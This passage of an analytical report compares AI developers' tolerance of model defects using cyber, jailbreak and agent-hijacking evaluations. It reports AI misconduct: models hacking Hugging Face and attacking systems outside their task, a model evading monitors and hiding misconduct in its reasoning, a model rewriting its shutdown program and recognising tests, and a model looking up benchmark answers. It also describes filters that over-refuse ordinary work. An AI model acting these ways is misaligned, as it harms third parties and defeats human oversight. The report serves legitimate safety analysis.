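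But OpenAI was not behind its competitors in general capability, and its rules allowed the release. It rated GPT-5.5 below the highest level of danger, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 With Expanded Agentic Capabilities*. It had also been developing safeguards against criminal hackers since the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, so it may simply have been better prepared than Anthropic.

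Anthropic may also have lost fewer sales than it seems by restricting access to Mythos Preview, because it may not have had enough computing capacity to serve everyone. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and even in June Anthropic limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 because it was unsure of having enough capacity.

### Fable 5 and its refusals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its public version of the technology, on 9 June. Separate AI systems check each request, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any that look like hacking, along with most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic knew these filters would catch many harmless requests, and wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

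Anthropic gained speed by giving up some of the product's usefulness, rather than safety as in most race models. Its customers had to put up with unnecessary refusals from filters that mostly protected other people. Competition for customers should favour fewer refusals, so this choice supports the explanation based on hazard.

Anthropic could still keep some of the customers it annoyed, because approved security organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber filters. OpenAI later did something similar. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders, many of whom had complained about refusals.

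Anthropic also tolerated a known weakness in the filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. AISI's Xander Davies said his team needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions, and two more days to make the model carry out some multi-step tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic disclosed AISI's progress when it released the model, and argued that nobody can prevent every jailbreak.

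### Orders and requests from the US government

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Because Anthropic suspended the models in response to a government order, the suspension is evidence of what the government would tolerate rather than what Anthropic would.

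The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also causes more refusals in ordinary programming. If this account is correct, government pressure led Anthropic to repair a defect that added almost no risk. But Anthropic had an interest in describing the defect as minor.

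Anthropic's defence also shows why a model's hazard is hard to separate from its developer's position in the race. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 had the abilities in question. This marginal-risk argument may be sound, but it depends on what a rival has already released.

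The order is poor evidence of which company's model was more dangerous. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and finds no clear reason for singling out Anthropic. Some people suspected a political motive, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes this to a government request and objects to such requests becoming the long-term default. According to Cyber Security News, two White House offices made the request, and Sam Altman told employees that the government would approve access customer by customer. The announcement also cites uncertainty about Sol's abilities as a reason for the phased release, so some of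 the caution may have been OpenAI's own. But OpenAI evidently wanted a wider release, so the limited preview is weak evidence of voluntary restraint.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous hacking abilities. A model is *High* if it removes existing obstacles to cyberattacks on a large scale. It is *Critical* if it meets either of two conditions:

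- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models it rates High, and also during development for those it rates Critical. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical because the model found flaws in two browsers but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

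On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Separately, OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after the July incident in which its models hacked another company, Hugging Face. It delayed some larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August.

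OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, initially reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. OpenAI didn't give the original release date in either announcement, so the length of the delay is unclear. The interrupted training is arguably better evidence of restraint, because it could slow future models as well as this one. But the break-in had embarrassed OpenAI and harmed another company, so even a company indifferent to wider hazards would have had a reason to stop.

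OpenAI reports that, in tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, tried to attack systems outside its task in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did.

The released model still had known defects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result of zero, although the tests were different. OpenAI kept the model on sale after AISI's report, so it tolerated this defect too.

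### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's weights. The table gives the figures from CAISI (2026), including those for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking in June. A dash means the assessment gives no figure.

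| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Exploits of the most severe kind | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 averaged about as many steps as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the public. A developer that cared only about hazard might therefore have released Kimi K3 to everyone, so Moonshot's general release of the model doesn't show that it was more tolerant than the leaders.

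Kimi K3's safeguards are more informative. They did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the simulated network, and the model's one complete attack suggests it could break into a small, poorly defended company if someone gave it initial access. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results can't be used to compare how often the models refuse. But Anthropic and OpenAI had invested heavily in refusals and filters by then, while Moonshot was about to publish weights it could not recall.

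Much more capable models were already on sale, which Moonshot could cite in its defence, but criminals had to get past those models' safeguards first. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 went six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, so it added more risk than a comparison with the American models suggests. Moonshot thus seems to have tolerated a moderately hazardous defect that the leaders tried to repair. We can't tell from a single follower whether its position in the race was the cause, since weak safeguards could also reflect limited resources or a deliberate choice to leave safety to users.

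### The December test of OpenAI's models

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results that AISI published on 1 December:

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
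|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. In another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, compared with 17 percent for Sol, but neither model solved any challenges at the highest level, "Elite".

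In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of forbidden requests and GPT-6 Astra 8.5 percent, about a fifth as many. Astra's better refusals would offset the greater hazard if an average request that got through did up to about five times as much harm as with Sol. For well-protected networks, the increase in harm could be more than fivefold, since Sol never broke into Zero Energy and Astra did in every run it completed. This calculation leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, such as filters and account reviews, which could reduce the harm considerably.

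The test cannot yet show whether OpenAI was more tolerant than its rivals. AISI says only that it expects to test other developers' models in the future (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026).

### Hazard, position and the length of delays

Anthropic and OpenAI were both stricter with their more dangerous models. Anthropic sold its Opus models to everyone while it held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without any reported delay but slowed down for Astra. Each company's culture probably changed little in those months, and the race between them stayed close. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where capabilities are public, developers this close would take almost no precautions. The companies' restraint suggests that developers tolerate less when a model is more dangerous.

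The public waited about two months for the abilities of Mythos Preview. Astra, which was more dangerous, came out less than four weeks after OpenAI's warning. If hazard alone determined the delay, Astra's should have been longer. OpenAI may have needed less time because it could build on safeguards from earlier models. It also had more to lose by waiting, because Fable 5 had been back on sale since July.

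The other releases also look timed to respond to rivals. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol 17 days after Fable 5. OpenAI can't have built Sol in 17 days, and says it spent several weeks testing the safeguards. A rival's launch could have affected when OpenAI announced the model, but OpenAI doesn't mention one in the announcement.

Race position seems to have mattered most at the middle level of hazard. For models below the Critical level, Anthropic restricted access, OpenAI added safeguards and sold to everyone, and Moonshot released a weaker model whose safeguards didn't work. At the Critical level, OpenAI accepted a delay despite a close rival. This resembles Choi and colleagues' model, in which competition leads companies to deploy too early only when the technology is fairly unlikely to be unsafe. In the regression described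 earlier, *k* would be negative, the opposite of what Anthropic's written policy implies for automated AI research. However, OpenAI is the only developer in this comparison that has rated a model Critical, and it was at the front then. A follower with an equally dangerous model might not wait.

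## Open-weight and closed developers

Moonshot was behind the leaders when it released Kimi K3, and it also published the model's weights (its parameters). Either fact could explain the model's weak safeguards. Most open-weight developers are followers, so comparing leaders with followers often also means comparing closed models with open ones. The difference between open and closed models matters because the same defect can do more harm in an open-weight model.

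### How openness changes hazard

A closed developer runs its model on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, filter requests, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that an open-weight developer permanently loses these options for every copy somebody downloads. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who did this to one of Meta's Llama models with less than $200 of computing power, and concludes that tests of the original model reveal little about the modified copies.

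*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences that forbid misuse offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer each tolerate a jailbreak that lets criminals commit ten frauds a week. If the closed developer repairs its safeguard after two weeks, criminals commit 20 frauds. The open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but criminals can keep using the old one until something better replaces it. If that takes 50 weeks, they commit 500 frauds, 25 times as many.

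The ratio is smaller if attackers keep finding new ways into the closed model. If they have a working jailbreak half the time, they commit 250 frauds with the closed model over the 50 weeks, and the open-weight model is only twice as harmful. This is a realistic concern, because the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026).

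Publishing a model's weights adds less risk of harm when a defect mainly hurts the model's own users than when it helps criminals. A company that dislikes an open-weight model's flattery can train it to flatter less, and the developer can't replace the company's copy with a worse version. A developer that set its standards by the risk of harm would therefore be stricter when publishing weights than when selling access, at least about defects that help criminals.

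Z.ai does not seem to have been stricter. The Next Web reports that its open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, whereas Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped write exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai is also a follower, so its position in the race could explain the weak safeguards as well as its openness could.

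### How far open-weight models trail

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

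Other estimates vary with the test and the date. The table includes figures from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of its research on the subject, and a longer-term estimate from Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
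| Interconnects | General ability | Since open models began | 6 to 18 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose from 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

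AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards. That time is useful only if fixes reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

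Among the leading models, almost all the closed ones rank above the open ones. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A regression on those eight models alone could not separate the effect of openness on defects from the effect of being behind.

The overlap has plausible causes. A leader can charge a high price for access to a model that nobody can match, so it loses a lot by giving the model away. A follower loses less and may gain users. Interconnects also notes that open-weight developers work with far smaller budgets, which would tend to keep them behind and leave them less money for safety testing. To separate the effect of openness from that of race position, we need examples of leaders that publish weights or followers that don't.

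### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI is a leader, but in August 2025 it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Comparing it with OpenAI's closed models keeps the company constant. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three models below as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. In some tests, an outsider hid harmful instructions in material the agent used. In others, the user was malicious. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully achieved the harmful goal. All three ran in the same agent software from OpenAI.

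| Area and measure | gpt-oss-120b (open) | GPT-5.2 (closed) | GPT-5.4 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas: ordinary tasks completed | 36.2% | 80.5% | 85.3% |
| All areas: hidden attacks that succeeded | 28.5% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| All areas: malicious users who succeeded | 46.5% | 58.8% | 51.0% |
| Telecoms: ordinary tasks completed | 65.0% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Telecoms: hidden attacks that succeeded | 53.1% | 43.3% | 20.8% |
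| Telecoms: malicious users who succeeded | 56.0% | 60.7% | 38.5% |
| Windows: ordinary tasks completed | 67.9% | 74.6% | 77.5% |
| Windows: hidden attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Windows: malicious users who succeeded | 33.3% | 44.6% | 47.9% |

Although attacks succeeded least often against the open-weight model across all areas, Chen and colleagues don't consider it secure. They found that it went along with most attacks but often failed to finish them, just as it failed to finish most ordinary tasks.

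The comparison is fairer in telecoms and Windows, because gpt-oss-120b came within ten percentage points of the two closed models on ordinary tasks there. It was more vulnerable than both to hidden attacks, though only slightly in Windows. Against malicious users, it did better than both in Windows and fell between them in telecoms. These results suggest that its safeguards are about as good as the closed models' safeguards, or somewhat worse.

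The test may make the open-weight model look safer than it is, because Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, a close relative of the two closed models. They also left the open-weight model's safeguards in place, although a criminal could remove them. They conclude that open models are easier to misuse, but they rely mainly on the results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The figures for gpt-oss-120b don't support the general claim.

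OpenAI has published a relatively weak model and kept its more capable models closed. A company concerned about safety would do this, but so would one protecting its sales, because a model that fails most tasks hardly competes with OpenAI's paid products.

### Mistral and the closed followers

Mistral and xAI are both followers, and both got an overall F in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. Mistral is known for open-weight models, while xAI's main models are closed. Mistral got an F in five of the index's six domains, xAI in three, and Meta, whose leading model is now also closed, in one. The closed followers therefore did better, although Mistral's overall score was only 0.32 points below xAI's.

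Openness is a weak explanation for this gap. Z.ai also publishes weights but scored higher than xAI. Mistral's models were also the least capable in the Index, which would justify the absence of some tests for dangerous abilities.

Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type, but no tests of dangerous capabilities. A year later it still lacked a full safety framework, though it could publish one without closing its models. Its low grade therefore seems to depend more on its leaders' tendency to play down the risks of advanced AI, and perhaps on its resources, than on how it releases its models.

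In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that customers can add as a safeguard. It checks text and images against rules that developers write as ordinary questions and can change without retraining the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026).

### Risk documentation on Hugging Face

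Thousands of smaller developers publish models on the website Hugging Face, which gives researchers a much larger sample. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) checked whether developers described their models' risks and limitations. Of 456,545 usable projects, 15.9 percent reported an evaluation of the model and only 2.2 percent documented risks.

They then studied the projects that had published their training data and enough other information to meet strict definitions of open source. The paper's summary gives the number of these projects as 7,902, but the analysis uses 7,092, probably because someone swapped two digits. In this group, 7.9 percent documented risks. Developers who reported an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of documenting risks.

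Projects that entered Hugging Face's competitive leaderboard documented risks slightly more often than other projects did. The rate was 8.7 percent among the 789 entrants and, by subtraction, about 7.8 percent among the rest. If competition discourages disclosure, entrants should have documented risks less often, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

Among the entrants, however, projects with higher-scoring models were less likely to document risks. An increase of one standard deviation in leaderboard score was associated with 53 percent lower odds of documenting risks, after adjustment for factors such as model size and team size. For a project with an 8.7 percent chance of documenting risks, that would mean a drop to about 4 percent. Companies on the leaderboard were also less likely to document risks than other entrants, although the full sample showed no clear difference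 between companies and others.

This is the opposite of the pattern in the *AI Safety Index*, where companies with more capable models get better grades. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competing for performance distracts developers from risk. Competitiveness could also be measured in their data by how many times a developer submitted the same model. Frequent submitters documented risks somewhat more often, but the result did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

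The study has limited bearing on competing AI companies. Individuals, many of whom have no business to protect, made almost 88 percent of the usable projects. The researchers didn't judge whether the risk descriptions were adequate, and an undocumented risk may be one that the developer never noticed. The sample contains no closed models, so it can't show whether openness makes developers more or less careful.

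### The case for open weights

Open-weight developers argue that outsiders can examine their models more thoroughly. AISI agrees that some safety research requires the weights, including some of its own. But outsiders usually receive the weights at the same time as everyone else. If they then discover a serious defect, the developer can fix it in the next model but not in the copies people already have. Developers that publish weights may also withhold information about training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the training data information requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. Far.ai's jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini show that outsiders can find some defects without the weights.

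Another argument is that whoever deploys a model can add safeguards suited to its use. Chen and colleagues' results support this. When they ran GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, a different agent program, malicious users succeeded 38.6 percent of the time instead of 58.8 percent, and hidden attacks succeeded 35.6 percent of the time instead of 46.7 percent. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by only two percentage points. GPT-5.2 is a closed model, but the software around an open-weight model could presumably help in the same way.

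A hospital or bank that deploys an open-weight model has good reason to add safeguards, because an attack on its agent would hurt the organisation or its customers. A criminal who downloads and deploys the model has no reason to protect anyone from it. Safeguards added by deployers can therefore reduce the defects that affect customers, but they do little to stop the model from helping with fraud or break-ins.

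Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that Delangue overstates this benefit, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as criminal groups can. The incident shows that an open-weight model can help a company with skilled engineers, but most potential victims are less prepared.

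Unsuitable criteria can explain only a small part of Mistral's F in the *AI Safety Index*, which Mistral says penalises open developers. The clearest example of such a criterion is the indicator for protecting safeguards against further training, one of nine in the Current Harms domain. If the indicators count equally and Mistral got nothing for this one, full marks would add 4.3/9, or 0.48 points, to its domain score. Its overall score would rise by 0.08, from 0.33 to 0.41, which is still the lowest. Full marks for watermarking and user privacy as well would raise it to about 0.57, still below xAI's 0.65. These figures are approximate because reviewers choose their own weights.

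For open-weight models, the European Union's code of practice emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on them, because developers can't easily monitor these models after release, according to Özcan and colleagues. Mistral reportedly committed to this code in 2025. Mistral's F for risk assessment mostly concerns work that a company can do before publishing any weights.

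### Openness as strategy and belief

Publishing weights makes commercial sense for a follower. Mozilla calculates that the best open model in its September 2026 comparison was three points behind the closed leader at 60 percent of the price. Customers can run such a model on their own computers and keep their data private, which may matter more to them than the last few points of ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. Meta also fits the idea that openness is a strategy for followers, since it moved to a closed model as it was catching up.

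Moonshot fits this explanation less well. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out on 23 October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Moonshot published the weights anyway, after selling the model through its own service for 12 days. It may still have been a follower in market share, and free weights can attract users whom a high score alone would not.

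Some developers publish weights without any obvious competitive motive. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The main belief behind such projects is that people should be able to own and adapt the technology they depend on, which is more about independence than safety.

Beliefs about safety also matter. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, as Mistral's leaders seem to, will see little danger in giving up the power to recall a model. Closed developers' beliefs can also suit their interests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic once objected to open weights mainly because of intellectual property theft and now names safety as its main concern. Both arguments favor keeping weights closed, which protects Anthropic's sales. For most companies, openness is probably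 both a strategy and a belief, and the two are easiest to tell apart when a company catches up with its competitors and has more to lose by publishing its best model.

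## American and Chinese developers

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so comparing open with closed developers largely means comparing Chinese with American ones. Chinese developers also tend to be behind, have less computing power and answer to a different regulator. When a Chinese model does badly in a safety test, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparing companies within each country helps to separate these possible causes, because Chinese developers differ from one another and American developers differ even more.

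### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results from 19 benchmarks.

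In one safety test, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Another test measured *agent hijacking*, or attacks through hidden instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Press reports gave hijacking rates of 37 percent for R1 and 4 percent for American models, a ratio of only about nine, so these figures probably cover a different model or set of attacks from NIST's average of 12.

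According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the developers' services. This can only be true of the open-weight models, since nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Opus 4. The test shows what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model. It leaves out any filters that DeepSeek adds for its customers, so some of the gap between the DeepSeek and American models could come from DeepSeek's models being open-weight.

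### Later tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A test from May 2026 suggests that openness was not the main reason. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. With each of three jailbreaks, it complied with 98 to 100 percent of requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

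One of these jailbreaks had appeared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it still worked unchanged. Struppek and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to use it. DeepSeek therefore tolerated this weakness, either knowingly or by skipping a quick test for it. Lack of computing power is a poor excuse for missing such a short test, although repairing the weakness could take far more resources.

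DeepSeek then hired Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to test the version of V4 Pro dated 13 August. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that this version was much safer than the April one. But when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails around the model recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With these guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but people who download the weights don't get the guardrails.

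Concordia AI also tested whether V4 Pro would resist being switched off. The model rewrote the shutdown program in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. These figures are uncertain because the model often recognised that it was in a test. Chow (2026) describes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* how Chinese models went within a few months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the newest models could look safer than they are.

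V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas that Concordia AI examined. DeepSeek can therefore partly defend its tolerance of defects on the grounds that its model is less hazardous. The improvement since April also shows that a developer can become less tolerant of defects while it is still behind its competitors.

### The interests of a government evaluator

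CAISI has reasons to want American models to look better. When it published the 2025 results, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. One of CAISI's stated duties is to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

CAISI has also published results that embarrass American companies. When it checked for cheating on a hacking benchmark, it found that GPT-5 had looked up answers online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one, while DeepSeek's models had not done so. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35 percent less to use than a similarly capable DeepSeek model, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

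Concordia AI provides an independent check by running the same tests on models from 15 American, Chinese and other developers. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes its results for the third quarter of 2025. The GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Risk from DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry, while xAI's Grok became much riskier in loss of control. In a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

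A Chinese evaluator also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to jailbreak, so CAISI's interests cannot explain the whole gap. But those interests may have influenced which companies CAISI compared. All four American models in its 2025 evaluation came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it compared one Chinese developer with the two strictest American ones. A comparison with xAI could have produced quite different results.

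### The eight-month estimate

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months when it came out in April. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's method resembles the one behind Epoch AI's index, but it assumes that success rises equally steeply with capability on every task instead of using a separate slope for each benchmark. CAISI reports capability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

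DeepSeek's own benchmark results imply a lag of only two months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement, as CAISI's scores show.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 71% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 33 |
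| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| Three mathematics contests | Mathematics | 96–97% | 96–100% | 0–3 |

The gap is large on three benchmarks and small on the other six. The three are the only hacking benchmark in this table, the only abstract reasoning benchmark, and PortBench, one of two in software engineering. CAISI weights five subject areas equally, so these three benchmarks carry about half the weight. CAISI developed two of the three. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

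The private tests also have the advantage that a developer cannot train its model on tasks it has never seen. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, whereas DeepSeek selected the ones it published. V4 Pro also scores level with GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, which uses a larger set of benchmarks. Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it is less precise than CAISI's margin of error suggests. That margin is 28 points for V4 Pro, or about two weeks of progress at the recent American pace, and it does not cover the choice of benchmarks.

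The estimate also describes one company at one time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that in general ability the model, released in June, matched an American model six months older, and in hacking it matched one four months older. Estimates of the national gap varied that month. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, but also cites Stanford's AI Index Report, which found that Chinese models had largely caught up in quality. By August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed Z.ai's next model roughly at the front on agentic programming benchmarks. Whether followers appear to tolerate more defects can therefore depend on how a test measures who is behind.

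### Differences within each country

Z.ai and DeepSeek both publish their models' weights and follow Chinese rules, and in June 2026 they were only one point apart on Epoch AI's index. Differences between their safeguards are therefore hard to attribute to openness, regulation or competitive position.

CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with the most effective of 31 public attacks, which it hid in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of these attempts succeeded. CAISI then used software to develop new attacks against each model it tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than V4 Pro and the other Chinese models in the test.

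GLM-5.2 still had the gaps mentioned earlier in biology and exploit writing. It refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards for this model.

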